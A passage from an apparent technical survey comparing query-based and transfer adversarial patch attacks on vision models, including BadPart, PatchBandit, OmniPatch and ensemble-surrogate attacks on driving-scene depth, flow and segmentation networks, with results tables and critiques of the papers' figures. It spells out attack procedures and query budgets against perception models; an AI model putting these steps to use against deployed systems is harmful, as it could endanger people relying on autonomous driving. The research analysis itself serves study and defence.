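Croce and colleagues tested Patch-RS on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard classification dataset, with a patch covering 0.8% of the image and a limit of 10,000 queries. The attack succeeded on 87.8% of images with the VGG network and 79.5% with ResNet, compared with 98.3% and 82.2% for a white-box attack. The median number of queries, including failed attacks, was 429 for VGG and 438 for ResNet. So for at least half the images, the random starting patch and hundreds of changes to it failed to fool the network. Occlusion alone therefore can't explain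 most of the successes.

These results are for image classification, and the query counts may not apply to segmentation, where an attack usually has to change many labels instead of one. An attacker could easily adapt the search to segmentation by replacing L with mIoU or the share of unchanged labels.

#### How often should the patch move?

In the main test, Patch-RS tried one new position after every four changes to the pixels. Croce and colleagues also tried other ratios, with these results:

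| Position changes : pixel changes | Success, VGG | Success, ResNet | Median queries, VGG | Median queries, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 76.8% | 72.0% | 779 | 731 |
| 4 : 1 | 82.4% | 75.3% | 485 | 443 |
| 1 : 1 | 86.8% | 79.6% | 352 | 316 |
| 1 : 4 | 87.8% | 79.5% | 429 | 438 |

Spending most of the queries on position clearly weakened the attack. An equal split succeeded about as often as the 1:4 ratio and had a lower median query count. Moving the patch often may help on easy images, where a good position is nearly enough, while harder images need more work on the pixels.

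Every version in this ablation moves the patch, so the results show how to divide queries between position and pixels, but not how much better a moving patch is than a fixed one.

#### Random search against estimated gradients on classifiers

Croce and colleagues also adapted a white-box patch attack called LOAP (Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches) by giving it estimated gradients instead of real ones. Each iteration used ten queries to estimate the gradient and one to test a possible move of the patch. The attack succeeded on 55.1% of images with VGG and 40.6% with ResNet, far below Patch-RS at the same query limit.

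Random search also outperformed gradient estimation when the patch had to be universal (one patch for all images) and produce a chosen label. With patches covering 5% of the image, the random-search method Patch-RS succeeded 70.8% of the time on VGG, compared with 45.8% for ZO-AdaMM, the better of two gradient-estimation methods. Success rates were lower on ResNet, at 30.4% for Patch-RS and 15.5% for the best gradient-estimation method.

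The universal attack's stated budget of 100,000 is the number of iterations. Each iteration tests a patch on 30 training images, so the attack uses three million queries in total. A random search for a universal patch needs a group of images at every step, because a change that strengthens the attack on one image may weaken it on others.

### BadPart: one small square at a time

BadPart, by Cheng and colleagues, is the main query-based patch attack on depth and optical-flow models. The patch stays in a fixed position, normally the centre of the image, and the search changes only the patch's pixels. A patch covering 1% of the image is 57 pixels wide and has 57 × 57 × 3 = 9,747 colour values.

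The search goes as follows:

1. Fill the patch with vertical stripes of random colours.
2. Choose a small square inside the patch. On a 57-pixel patch, the square is 9 pixels wide at first and shrinks to one or two.
3. Make 20 noise patterns for the square. Each raises or lowers every colour value in it by ε, which starts at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Query the model with each pattern on one training image, and record how much the error rises or falls.
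5. Combine the patterns into an estimated gradient and use it to update the square.
6. Measure the new patch on five validation images. If it sets a new record, keep working on this square. Otherwise, choose another.

When a square doesn't improve on the best result so far, the attack also reduces ε by 2%, so later trials make smaller changes. According to the published algorithm, one update takes about 26 queries: 20 for the noise patterns, one for the unchanged patch and five for validation.

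#### How scores become a gradient

Let g be the true gradient of the error with respect to the square's colour values, which the attacker can't see. If noise pattern δ_i is small, it changes the error by approximately

Δ_i ≈ g · δ_i

Each entry of δ_i is independently +ε or −ε. Over many patterns, the average of Δ_i δ_i therefore approaches ε²g, which points in the same direction as g. A step along this average moves the square towards patterns that raise the error and away from those that lower it.

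BadPart adjusts the scores before it adds up the patterns. Suppose five patterns change the error by +4, +2, −1, −1 and −0.5. The attack first divides the gains by the largest gain and the losses by the size of the largest loss, which gives 1, 0.5, −1, −1 and −0.5. It then divides the two gains by two and the three losses by three, so that the more common outcome doesn't dominate. The final weights are 0.5, 0.25, −0.33, −0.33 and −0.17.

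Twenty patterns give a very rough estimate. In an idealised case without the score adjustments, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about

√(b / (b + d − 1))

for b patterns and d colour values, where 1 would be a perfect match. For a 9 × 9 square, d is 243 and the cosine is about 0.28. For the whole 57-pixel patch it is only 0.05.

A small square also contains only a small part of the gradient, so it isn't always better. If the gradient were spread evenly over the patch, the two effects would almost cancel for steps of equal length. A small square has a real advantage only where the model is unusually sensitive, so it matters which square is chosen.

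#### Choosing the square

For the first 100 squares, BadPart chooses places within the patch at random. After that, it uses a map of the error that the current patch causes at each pixel. It smooths this map and chooses position z with probability proportional to

exp(M(z) / max M)

where M(z) is the smoothed error at z. If all the errors are positive, the likeliest position is at most e, or 2.7, times as likely as the least likely one. The search therefore favours places with large errors but keeps trying the others.

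This method assumes that pixels in an area with large errors are good pixels to change. That assumption makes sense when the patch mainly affects the predictions underneath it, but it would be a poor guide for a segmentation attack aimed at distant pixels, because an error map doesn't show which part of the patch caused a distant error.

### How well does BadPart work?

Cheng and colleagues attacked four depth models and three optical-flow models trained on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. They built each universal patch with 100 training scenes and five validation scenes, then tested it on 100 new ones. Each attack ran until it stopped improving or had used a million queries.

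The comparison includes adapted versions of three patch attacks designed for classifiers. GenAttack uses a genetic algorithm, HardBeat estimates gradients from final labels, and Patch-RS is the random search described above. The table gives the error for patches covering 1% of the image, in metres for the depth models and pixels for the flow models.

| Model | GenAttack | HardBeat | Patch-RS | BadPart | White-box |
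|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 (depth) | 0.05 | 7.76 | 56.83 | 79.29 | 89.23 |
| DepthHints (depth) | 0.30 | 2.25 | 21.21 | 71.14 | 89.47 |
| SQLDepth (depth) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 28.63 | 48.74 | 55.09 |
| PlaneDepth (depth) | 0.61 | 0.83 | 4.07 | 48.22 | 90.11 |
| FlowNetC (flow) | 5.42 | 4.21 | 5.32 | 583.20 | 2,403.32 |
| FlowNet2 (flow) | 2.24 | 12.30 | 2.64 | 30.72 | 55.81 |
| PWC-Net (flow) | 1.93 | 2.04 | 2.35 | 4.87 | 53.68 |

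BadPart caused the largest error of any black-box attack on every model, and also when patches covered 2% and 3% of the image. On three of the depth models, its error was 80 to 89% of the white-box error. These percentages may overstate how close BadPart came to the white-box attack, because the white-box errors on Monodepth2 and DepthHints stay near 90 metres at every patch size, which suggests that the models' output has an upper limit. On optical flow, BadPart reached only 24% of the white-box error on FlowNetC and 9% on PWC-Net.

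Some of the flow errors are too large to be physically plausible. The images are 1,024 pixels wide, so an error of 2,403 pixels means the model predicts movement of more than two image widths between consecutive frames. Such a prediction is useless for navigation, but a simple plausibility check could catch it.

Cheng and colleagues measure only the patched area, so these results show only that a patch can make its own surface appear much further away, or appear to move when it is still. They are not evidence of effects outside the patch, such as a wrong distance for a car beside it, or that a black-box patch can change distant segmentation labels, as the white-box patches of Nakka and Salzmann and of Mirsky did.

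#### How reliable is the ranking?

The ranking depends partly on the number of queries. On FlowNet2 with a 2% patch, HardBeat led until about 120,000 queries, when BadPart overtook it. After 300,000 queries, BadPart led in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and patch size. The exception was Monodepth2 with a 1% patch, where Patch-RS reached 36.3 metres and BadPart 20.4.

Results also seem to vary between runs. For the same 2% patch and 300,000 queries on Monodepth2, Cheng and colleagues report 66.2 metres in one place and 74.7 in another. They give no average over repeated runs, so a difference of a few metres between two versions is weak evidence that one is better.

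GenAttack and HardBeat were designed for classifiers, and a depth model has no labels for HardBeat to use. Cheng and colleagues had to adapt both attacks, and the adaptation may explain some of their weak performance. The results therefore don't prove that genetic algorithms and label-based searches are unsuited to dense prediction.

They also compared BadPart with two more attacks designed for classifiers, this time making a new patch for each image. One, Adv-watermark, uses an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the position and transparency of a watermark. After 100,000 queries, it caused an error of 2.2 metres on Monodepth2, compared with 76.9 metres for BadPart. Nearly all of that 2.2-metre error was there from the start, so adjusting the watermark achieved very little on this model.

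#### Which parts of the method matter?

An ablation after 300,000 queries switched BadPart's refinements on and off:

| Refinements in use | Monodepth2, metres | FlowNet2, pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 6.9 |
| Scores divided by the largest gain or loss | 42.0 | 8.8 |
| Scores divided by the number of gains or losses | 43.9 | 3.4 |
| Both score adjustments | 52.3 | 4.9 |
| Squares chosen from the error map | 54.9 | 15.2 |
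| All three | 60.5 | 17.1 |

Choosing squares from the error map helped most, and more than doubled the error on FlowNet2. That is a large effect for a rule that makes one place at most about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as another, so repeated runs would be useful.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that every refinement plays a vital role, but on FlowNet2, dividing by the number of gains or losses weakened the attack. It lowered the error from 6.9 to 3.4 pixels on its own, and from 8.8 to 4.9 when added to the other score adjustment. The table has no row that combines the error map with only the other adjustment, so the full method might do better on optical flow without the division.

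The ablation also helps compare estimated gradients with random search, because every version in it estimates gradients. Without refinements, BadPart reached 38.4 metres on Monodepth2, while Patch-RS reached 57.7 metres with a 2% patch and the same number of queries. The ablation probably used a 2% patch too, since the full method's result is close to its other 2% results. On FlowNet2, BadPart without refinements did better than Patch-RS, with 6.9 pixels against 1.8. BadPart's advantage over random search may therefore come largely from using an error map to choose which squares to change. A random search that used the same error map would test this directly.

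### What does a smaller query budget buy?

A million queries is more than many attackers could send unnoticed. Cheng and colleagues also tried much smaller budgets, with patches covering 2% of the image:

| Queries | Monodepth2, universal | Monodepth2, per image | FlowNet2, universal | FlowNet2, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9 m | 3.2 m | 2.1 px | 2.1 px |
| 5,000 | 2.0 m | 6.1 m | 2.3 px | 7.5 px |
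| 10,000 | 2.4 m | 9.1 m | 2.3 px | 13.1 px |
| 20,000 | 5.5 m | 13.3 m | 2.6 px | 30.1 px |

The universal patch hardly improves over the first 10,000 queries, partly because the search chooses its first 100 squares at random. This takes at least 2,000 queries, even counting only the noise patterns, so an attacker with 1,000 queries never reaches the stage that uses the error map.

The per-image attack needs fewer queries for a single image, but it must be repeated for every new image. A universal patch for Monodepth2 took 50,000 queries to cause an error of 19.4 metres. The per-image attack passes that level between 20,000 and 30,000 queries, so the universal patch needs fewer queries in total for three or more images. For FlowNet2, the universal patch took 300,000 queries to cause an error of 19.6 pixels, which the per-image attack exceeds within 20,000. The universal patch therefore needs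 fewer queries in total only after at least 15 images.

The images used to build a patch don't have to come from the dataset on which the model was trained. Cheng and colleagues built patches with scenes from either KITTI or nuScenes, another driving dataset, and tested them on KITTI scenes. After 300,000 queries, Monodepth2's error was 78.4 metres with the nuScenes patches, compared with 66.2 metres with the KITTI patches. FlowNetC's error was lower with the nuScenes patches, at 504 pixels compared with 696.

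A patch that works anywhere in the image is harder to make. To build one, BadPart averages gradient estimates from three random positions, which roughly triples the number of queries per update. After a million queries, the average error over 100 random test positions was 46.6 metres on DepthHints and 484 pixels on FlowNetC. Averaging makes the patch less dependent on its position, but BadPart doesn't search for the most damaging position.

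#### A test on Google's portrait model

Cheng and colleagues also attacked a Google demonstration that estimates depth in portrait photographs. They used ten portraits, each 256 × 192 pixels, and a 31 × 31 patch covering about 2% of the picture. This time they tried to make the patched area seem closer. After 50,000 queries, its average estimated distance fell by about 44%, from 0.431 to 0.243.

The paper gives these distances in centimetres, which can't be right for a portrait, so only the relative change is informative. It doesn't mention a separate set of test portraits, so the result may apply only to the ten used to build the patch. Even so, the test shows that BadPart can work on a model that other people trained and deployed.

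The attack took less than four hours because the demonstration had no rate limit. Cheng and colleagues give a limit of one query per second for Clipdrop's depth service, and at that rate 50,000 queries would take about 14 hours. The Google test may also be a poor model of an attack on a closed service, because the demonstration appears to use TensorFlow.js, a library for running models in the user's browser. If so, an attacker might be able to obtain the weights and use a white-box attack instead.

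### PatchBandit: grow the patch when progress stalls

With both BadPart and Patch-RS, the attacker must choose the patch size in advance. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, an attack that sets the patch size during the search. It makes a separate patch for each image and tries to lower an object detector's confidence in the class it originally detected most strongly.

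The attack divides the image into a grid of possible positions and describes each with four numbers. These cover how close the position is to an object, how much it overlaps the object, how much texture the area has and whether it touches the edge of the image. A simple linear model predicts from these numbers how well a patch would work there:

r = w · φ(ℓ) + noise

where r is the drop in confidence, φ(ℓ) is the description of position ℓ, and w is a set of weights that the attacker has to learn. PatchBandit uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options against repeating good ones. At each step, it draws plausible weights at random, given the results so far, and picks the position that looks best under them. When it knows little, the draws vary widely and it tries many positions. As evidence accumulates, the draws become more alike and the search concentrates on a few.

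PatchBandit adds random noise to the patch's pixels at the chosen position, scores the results and adjusts the pixels towards the noise that worked best. This is similar to BadPart's gradient estimate but covers the whole patch at once. If several steps bring no improvement, PatchBandit enlarges the current patch to the next size and continues from there.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues count an attack as successful when confidence in the original class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower. The table compares the growing patch with patches of two fixed sizes. YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN are convolutional detectors, and YOLOS is a transformer.

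| Detector | Growing patch: success | Growing patch: median area | Fixed, 14.8% of image | Fixed, 3.7% of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 71.1% | 48.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 79.6% | 66.2% |
| YOLOS | 59.1% | 8.3% | 55.4% | 36.0% |

The growing patch succeeded more often than the large fixed one while covering less of the image. Starting small seems especially useful on Faster R-CNN, where the median patch covered less than 1% of the image. But the growing patch also used more queries, so its size may not explain the whole difference.

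Occlusion is a more serious problem, because the search favours positions near or on an object, and a patch covering 8% of the image could hide it. The reported variants include no random patch of the same size, so we can't tell how many objects disappeared because of the pattern.

The method for choosing positions also contributed little. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues removed the descriptions of each position, success rose slightly on YOLOv5, from 77.5% to 78.9%, and on YOLOS, from 59.1% to 61.3%, and didn't change on Faster R-CNN. These results undermine their conclusion that placement is key to the attack's efficiency. The descriptions rely on human-drawn boxes around the objects, which a real attacker wouldn't have, although the detector's own boxes could probably replace them.

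The paper's query counts conflict. One table gives a median of 1,079 queries for YOLOv5, and another gives 49. For Faster R-CNN, the medians are 177 and 8. In both cases the larger number is about 22 times the smaller, so the smaller may count search steps of about 22 queries each. The paper claims to need over a thousand times fewer queries than an earlier attack, but this depends on the figure of 49. With 1,079 queries, it needs about a hundred times fewer, though the earlier attack produced a universal patch.

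The reported drop in confidence on Faster R-CNN is also only 0.075, although almost 90% of attacks supposedly met a rule requiring a drop of at least 0.25. These two figures can't both be correct if they measure the same thing. PatchBandit is therefore more useful as a design for combining position, size and pixels than as evidence of how little effort such an attack needs.

### Why attacks on the whole image need fewer queries

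Some recent attacks on segmentation need only a few dozen queries, but they can alter the whole image. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which uses only the model's final decision. It adds faint noise across the image, so it is not a patch attack.

DPAttack builds its first noise pattern without querying the model, using image frequencies to which neural networks tend to be sensitive. It then reverses the noise in connected groups of pixels and keeps the reversals that let weaker noise fool the model. Working with groups keeps the search small, much as BadPart's squares do.

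Liu and colleagues tested it on SAM, a segmentation model that outlines objects without naming them. With a limit of 50 queries, the best version succeeded on 36.0% of images, compared with 4.5% for ADBA, an earlier label-only attack. Successful attacks took 14 queries on average. If each failed attack used all 50 queries, the average over all images would be about 37.

DPAttack uses far fewer queries than BadPart, which needs tens of thousands, but the difference doesn't measure how much better its search is because the attacks have different constraints and goals. DPAttack's whole-image noise can disturb every prediction directly, while BadPart's patch has to affect predictions from a small area. DPAttack also stops at a success threshold, whereas BadPart keeps trying to increase the error. Chen and Shan's stripes, which took 50 queries or fewer, also covered the whole image. None of these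 figures is a realistic query budget for a patch attack on segmentation.

### The methods side by side

The table adds AP-PCO and SegPAR, the scattered-pixel attack by Song and colleagues, for comparison.

| Method | What it searches | Feedback needed | Numbers to set | Queries | Task tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-PCO, Li and colleagues | Position and ten colours | A score computed from the output | 32 | 201 per population member, per image | Visible-infrared segmentation, crowd counting and fusion |
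| Patch-RS, Croce and colleagues | Position and every pixel | Class scores | 1,202 for a 20 × 20 patch | Up to 10,000 per image | Image classification |
| BadPart, Cheng and colleagues | Every pixel, at a fixed position | Depth or flow values | 9,747 for a 57 × 57 patch | Up to 1 million for a universal patch | Depth and optical flow |
| PatchBandit, MohajerAnsari and colleagues | Position, size and every pixel | Detection confidences | About 76,800 for a 160 × 160 patch | Medians of 177 to 1,079 per image, but the reports conflict | Object detection |
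| SegPAR, Song and colleagues (not a patch) | Positions and colours of scattered pixels | Label map | Position and colour of 3–4% of pixels | Up to 1,000 per image | Segmentation |
| DPAttack, Liu and colleagues (not a patch) | Direction of the noise across the image | Final decision only | One sign per colour value in the image | Up to 50 per image in the main segmentation test | Classification, detection and segmentation |

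## Can a patch fool a model the attacker has never queried?

Patch-RS and BadPart improve a patch by querying the target model. A patch for one image can take a few hundred queries, and a universal patch can take a million or more. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the patch entirely on surrogate models and never queries the target. This would suit someone who wants to fool a car's segmentation network but can't feed it images and read its label maps. But in the most direct test on segmentation, patches built on one model had almost no effect on six others. OmniPatch, a later attack, reports better results, but some of the damage may come from the patch covering part of the image.

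### Optimising on a surrogate

The attacker looks for the patch δ that maximises

E_x [ Σ_s w_s · L(f_s(x_δ), y) ]

Here x_δ is a training image with the patch in it, y is its correct label map, f_s is surrogate s, w_s is the weight given to that surrogate, and L is a loss that rises as the prediction gets worse. E_x is the average over training images. The attacker has the surrogates' parameters, so they can compute exact gradients instead of estimating them.

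The target doesn't appear in this formula, so the attack works only if the target responds to the patch as the surrogates do. Suppose the attacker moves the patch's pixel values a small distance η along a surrogate's gradient g_s. The target's loss then changes by about

η · ‖g_t‖ · cos(g_s, g_t)

where g_t is the target's own gradient, which the attacker can't see. If the two gradients are at right angles, the step damages the surrogate's prediction and leaves the target's alone. A 200 × 200 patch has 120,000 colour values, and two unrelated directions in a space that large have a cosine of only around 0.003. Transfer therefore depends on the two models having learned similar sensitivities.

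Segmentation models may have less in common than classifiers do, because they gather context in different ways. A patch that works through SegFormer's attention cannot work the same way in a purely convolutional network. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add in *SegTrans* that context can also compensate for damage to the image, so a model may still recognise a motorcycle in a noisy image because the rider is visible.

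The backbone seems to matter more than the rest of the network. *TranSegPGD* (Jia, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone to generate whole-image noise for Pascal VOC images. Noise from a standard white-box method lowered the mIoU of DeepLabV3 with the same backbone from 78.2% to 5.1%, but lowered that of a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone only from 79.1% to 36.9%. The paper's own method lowered the latter slightly further, to 34.6%.

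*SegTrans* tries to make the noise depend less on the surrogate's use of context. At each step, it blacks out most of the image and optimises the noise on the few random rectangles that remain. On one pair of models, this lowered the target's mIoU by 62.6 points, compared with 49.9 for an earlier ensemble attack. Both attacks could change any pixel by the same maximum amount, but the reported PSNR values imply that the *SegTrans* noise had about five times the mean squared size. Some of its advantage may come from using more of the allowed noise.

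### Seven driving models, seven patches

Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues tested patches rather than noise in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. They used six real-time convolutional networks (three sizes of PIDNet, two versions of BiSeNet, and ICNet) and the transformer SegFormer. For each model they trained one universal patch, 200 pixels wide, on the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, then tested every patch on every model with the validation images.

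The patch always sat at the centre of the image. At each step, they randomly rescaled, cropped and flipped the street scene, pasted in the patch, and adjusted its pixels to raise the average cross-entropy over the pixels the model still labelled correctly. Because they transformed the scene before adding the patch, the patch never changed size or angle. They call this more realistic, but a real patch would look smaller from further away.

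The table gives mIoU. The last column shows the lowest score that any of the other six models' patches produced.

| Target | Random patch | Its own patch | Best transferred patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 89.96% | 79.14% | 89.82% |
| PIDNet-M | 86.19% | 73.16% | 86.13% |
| PIDNet-S | 86.52% | 77.91% | 86.29% |
| ICNet | 65.55% | 62.04% | 65.38% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.10% | 65.05% | 71.15% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.44% | 29.91% | 68.44% |
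| SegFormer | 81.18% | 44.91% | 80.97% |

Across all 42 pairings of a patch with a model it wasn't made for, no patch lowered mIoU by more than 0.23 points beyond what a random patch did. This held even among the three PIDNets, which share a design.

Weak patches can't fully explain the failure to transfer. Several were mediocre even on the models they were trained on, but the BiSeNetV2 and SegFormer patches lowered their own models' scores by more than 35 points and still had no effect on other models. However, Shekhar and colleagues trained each patch on a single surrogate and used no technique to encourage transfer, so the results show that transfer doesn't happen by default but don't rule it out.

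#### Which classes suffer

The study also tracks each class's score while the patch trains, but only for the three PIDNets, each attacked with the patch trained on it. The scores for "road" and "sidewalk" fell a lot on PIDNet-L and PIDNet-S and less on PIDNet-M. The scores for "sky" and "vegetation" hardly fell, apart from a late drop for "sky" on PIDNet-L.

Shekhar and colleagues suggest that sky is a simple class and therefore hard to disturb. Its distance from the patch could also explain the result. The patch was at the centre of the image, while sky is usually at the top, and in their examples the convolutional networks made errors mostly near the patch. The patch optimised for SegFormer did affect remote areas, and in one scene the model labelled sky and vegetation as building. We can't infer from these results which classes a transferred patch would affect, since the transferred patches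 had little effect.

### Patches with a trigger

*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports more transfer, though with a very different attack and measure. The attack blends a pattern into an object such as a traffic sign, and the model's label for the object changes when a trigger, such as a traffic cone, appears nearby. An attack counts as successful only if the model gives the intended label both with and without the trigger.

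The attack succeeded 88 to 96% of the time on the model used to build the pattern. The success rate was 47 to 60% when patterns transferred between the two transformers, SegFormer and SETR, and 19 to 39% between either transformer and the convolutional DeepLabV3. This fits the idea that similar architectures share weaknesses. However, the success measure covers the object that carries the pattern, so these results don't show that remote effects transfer.

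The pattern was less clear in their depth experiments, where coloured light triggered the patch. Between the two convolutional models, the success rate was 18.5% in one direction and 6% in the other. Between the two transformers it was 2 to 5%, no better than the 0 to 6% between convolutional models and transformers. An attack counted as successful only if the patch made the object look nearer under one colour, further away under another, and normal without either, so partial transfer would count as failure.

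### OmniPatch

To overcome this problem, *OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar et al., 2026) trained one universal patch on two very different surrogates, SegFormer and PIDNet-S. The patch was then tested on four models not used in training: PIDNet-M, PIDNet-L, BiSeNetV1 and BiSeNetV2.

#### Choosing where the patch goes

The attack places the patch where SegFormer is least certain. It measures uncertainty at each pixel with normalised entropy,

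H = −(1 / log C) · Σ_c p_c log p_c

where C is the number of classes and p_c is the predicted probability of class c. H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when all classes are equally likely. Averaging H over the pixels of each class, and then over the dataset, gives each class a score. On Cityscapes, "pole" had the highest.

For each image, the attack then does the following:

1. Find the pixels that SegFormer labels as pole.
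2. Enlarge, or dilate, that region with a 5 × 5 window, which adds about two pixels on each side.
3. Discard any position where the patch would extend beyond the image.
4. Keep the 20% of remaining positions with the highest entropy, and pick one at random as the patch's centre.

If the image has no suitable pole, the position is random. Dilation can't make much difference here, because two pixels is tiny compared with a 200-pixel patch. The attacker uses the same pattern for every image but has to run SegFormer on each new scene to position it.

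#### Training in two stages

For the first ten epochs, OmniPatch attacks only SegFormer, on the theory that transformers are easier to disrupt with patches. The loss is a cross-entropy weighted to focus on pixels the model still labels correctly.

For the next ten epochs, it attacks both surrogates. It compares each pixel's predicted probabilities with and without the patch, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how different two distributions are. Pixels that change by more than the average get a weight of 0.7 and the rest get 0.3. This follows Jia and colleagues' idea that pixels whose predictions the attack has already changed a lot are more likely to be wrong on other models too.

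Two models can pull the patch in opposite directions, so the second stage adds an alignment loss:

L_align = −cos(g_SegFormer, g_PIDNet)

Both gradients are with respect to the patch's pixels. Minimising this loss favours patches for which the same change would harm both models. Such a patch may also fool a third model, but this isn't guaranteed.

Three more terms apply throughout. One draws SegFormer's attention to the patch, another breaks up the outlines of predicted regions, and the third, total variation, smooths the pattern by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. Training also varies the patch's size, angle and position.

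The code can't implement the equations exactly as published. With the stated γ = 0.7, the first-stage loss gives correctly classified pixels a weight of 0.3 and misclassified ones 0.7, the opposite of what the text describes. The total loss also adds cross-entropy, which the attacker wants to raise, to the alignment loss, which the attacker wants to lower, so one of the two terms needs a minus sign.

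#### Results

All figures are mIoU on Cityscapes. The baseline is Shekhar and colleagues' PIDNet-S patch, and the last three columns show OmniPatch in different positions.

| Model | Clean | Random patch | Baseline | OmniPatch, centre | OmniPatch, random position | OmniPatch, uncertain area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-M | 86.8% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 81.9% | 80.4% | 73.9% |
| PIDNet-L | 90.4% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 85.5% | 83.8% | 75.3% |
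| BiSeNetV1 | 71.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% | 66.9% | 66.9% | 64.1% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 69.1% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 64.1% | 63.2% | 60.4% |
| PIDNet-S (surrogate) | 87.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.9% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| SegFormer (surrogate) | 74.3% | 74.3% | – | 73.1% | 72.5% | 67.8% |

When placed as intended, OmniPatch lowered the four unseen models' mIoU by 7 to 15 points from the clean level. The paper reports these losses as relative decreases of 10.33 to 16.65 per cent.

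The comparison with the baseline changes both the patch and its position, because the baseline patch sat at the centre of the image. The random patch was apparently there too, since its scores almost exactly match those of Shekhar and colleagues on four models. The fairest comparison is therefore with OmniPatch at the centre, where it lowered the unseen models' scores by about 4 points more than the random patch did. This effect is modest, but far larger than any transfer in the earlier study.

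Moving the patch to uncertain areas lowered mIoU by another 8 to 10 points on the unseen PIDNets and another 3 to 4 on the BiSeNets. Occlusion could explain some of this drop. Poles are thin and often carry traffic lights and signs, so a patch centred on one can hide much of several small classes, which lowers mIoU whatever the pattern. A random patch in the same places would show how much of the drop comes from the pattern, but Aggarwal and colleagues don't report one.

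The results on the surrogate models are also odd. A patch normally does most harm to the models used to train it, but OmniPatch damaged PIDNet-L slightly more than its surrogate, PIDNet-S. SegFormer, which it attacked in both stages, lost only 1.2 points with the patch at the centre, whereas the patch that Shekhar and colleagues made for SegFormer alone lowered its score by 36 points in the same position. Aggarwal and colleagues ran SegFormer on smaller images to save memory, which may partly explain the difference. Even so, their results don't support the claim that SegFormer is the easier model to disrupt.

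The ablation gives some support to gradient alignment, since the unseen models scored 2 to 3 points higher without it. Replacing Jensen–Shannon divergence with the related Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Jia and colleagues used, raised the models' scores by only 0.3 to 1.3 points. Larger patches did more damage. PIDNet-M's score fell from 73.9% to 62.7% when the patch grew from 1.9% to 7.6% of the image. But a larger patch also hides more of the image, and there was no random patch of that size for comparison.

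Two of the four unseen models are larger versions of a surrogate, so the BiSeNets are the stronger test of transfer between designs. The title describes transfer between transformers and convolutional networks, but all four unseen models are convolutional, so the experiments don't test transfer to an unseen transformer.

### Spending a few queries to weight the surrogates

An attacker with limited access to the target can combine transfer with queries. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) does this for segmentation and object detection. The attack adds faint noise to the whole image rather than placing a patch, and it makes new noise for every image. In the segmentation tests, the noise changes each colour value by at most 8 out of 255.

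It starts by balancing the surrogates' losses. If surrogate i has loss L_i, its starting weight among N surrogates is

α_i = (Σ_j L_j) / (N · L_i)

so every product α_i L_i is the same. This matters for object detectors, where one surrogate's loss was nearly 60 times another's and would otherwise dominate. Segmentation losses are more alike, so balancing matters less there.

The attack then adjusts the weights for the target. It raises or lowers one surrogate's weight, rebuilds the noise on the surrogates, sends the image to the target and keeps the weight that works best. It needs so few queries because the search sets at most six numbers, one per surrogate, while the surrogates' gradients determine the noise itself. Most of the computation happens on the attacker's own machine and takes about 5.5 seconds per query with five surrogates.

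The table gives Cityscapes results for PSPNet and DeepLabV3. For the untargeted attack, it shows mIoU with six surrogates. For the targeted attack, which tries to give the largest region a chosen wrong label, it shows the share of pixels that took that label, with five surrogates.

| Target | Clean mIoU | Untargeted, 0 queries | Untargeted, 20 queries | Targeted, 0 queries | Targeted, 20 queries |
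|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 52% | 93% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 24% | 69% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 79.1% | 4.0% | 0.9% | 52% | 89% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 77.1% | 4.8% | 1.1% | 16% | 70% |

Queries helped the targeted attack more than the untargeted one, because transfer alone had already nearly destroyed the predicted maps in the untargeted case. Most of the untargeted attack's improvement came in the first three or four queries.

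All the surrogates had ResNet-50 backbones, so half the targets shared a backbone with them. On Pascal VOC, PSPNet with ResNet-101 scored 18.1% after 20 queries. When Cai and colleagues switched the surrogates to ResNet-101 backbones, the score fell to 4.0%. The surrogates' task also matters. Noise built only on object detectors had little effect on a segmentation model, while noise built on a mix of detectors and segmentation models fooled both.

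An attacker can also train a patch on several surrogates. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains one patch on several detectors and adjusts their weights during training, but uses no feedback from the target. *IAP* (2025), which attacks image classifiers, chooses the patch's position and starting pixels on a surrogate, then refines the pixels with at most 12,000 queries to the target. An attacker could try the same on segmentation by starting BadPart from a transferred patch instead of random stripes.

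### What each route needs

| Route | What the attacker needs | Queries to the target | What the attack produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, as in OmniPatch | Surrogates for the same task and labelled training images | None | One pattern for many images and, possibly, many models |
| Weighted surrogates, as in Cai and colleagues | Several surrogates and a score from the target's output | Up to 20 per image | Whole-image noise for one image and one target |
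| Queries only, as in BadPart | Continuous outputs from the target, but no surrogate | Tens of thousands to a million | One patch for many images, fitted to one target |

The results don't show which route is most effective, because OmniPatch's points of mIoU, BadPart's metres of depth error and the scores for whole-image noise measure different things. An attacker's choice depends mainly on their access to the target model. An attacker who relies on queries can watch the score and stop when the patch is good enough. One who relies on transfer alone can't tell whether the patch works until they use it, and such patches almost never worked in the study by Shekhar and colleagues.

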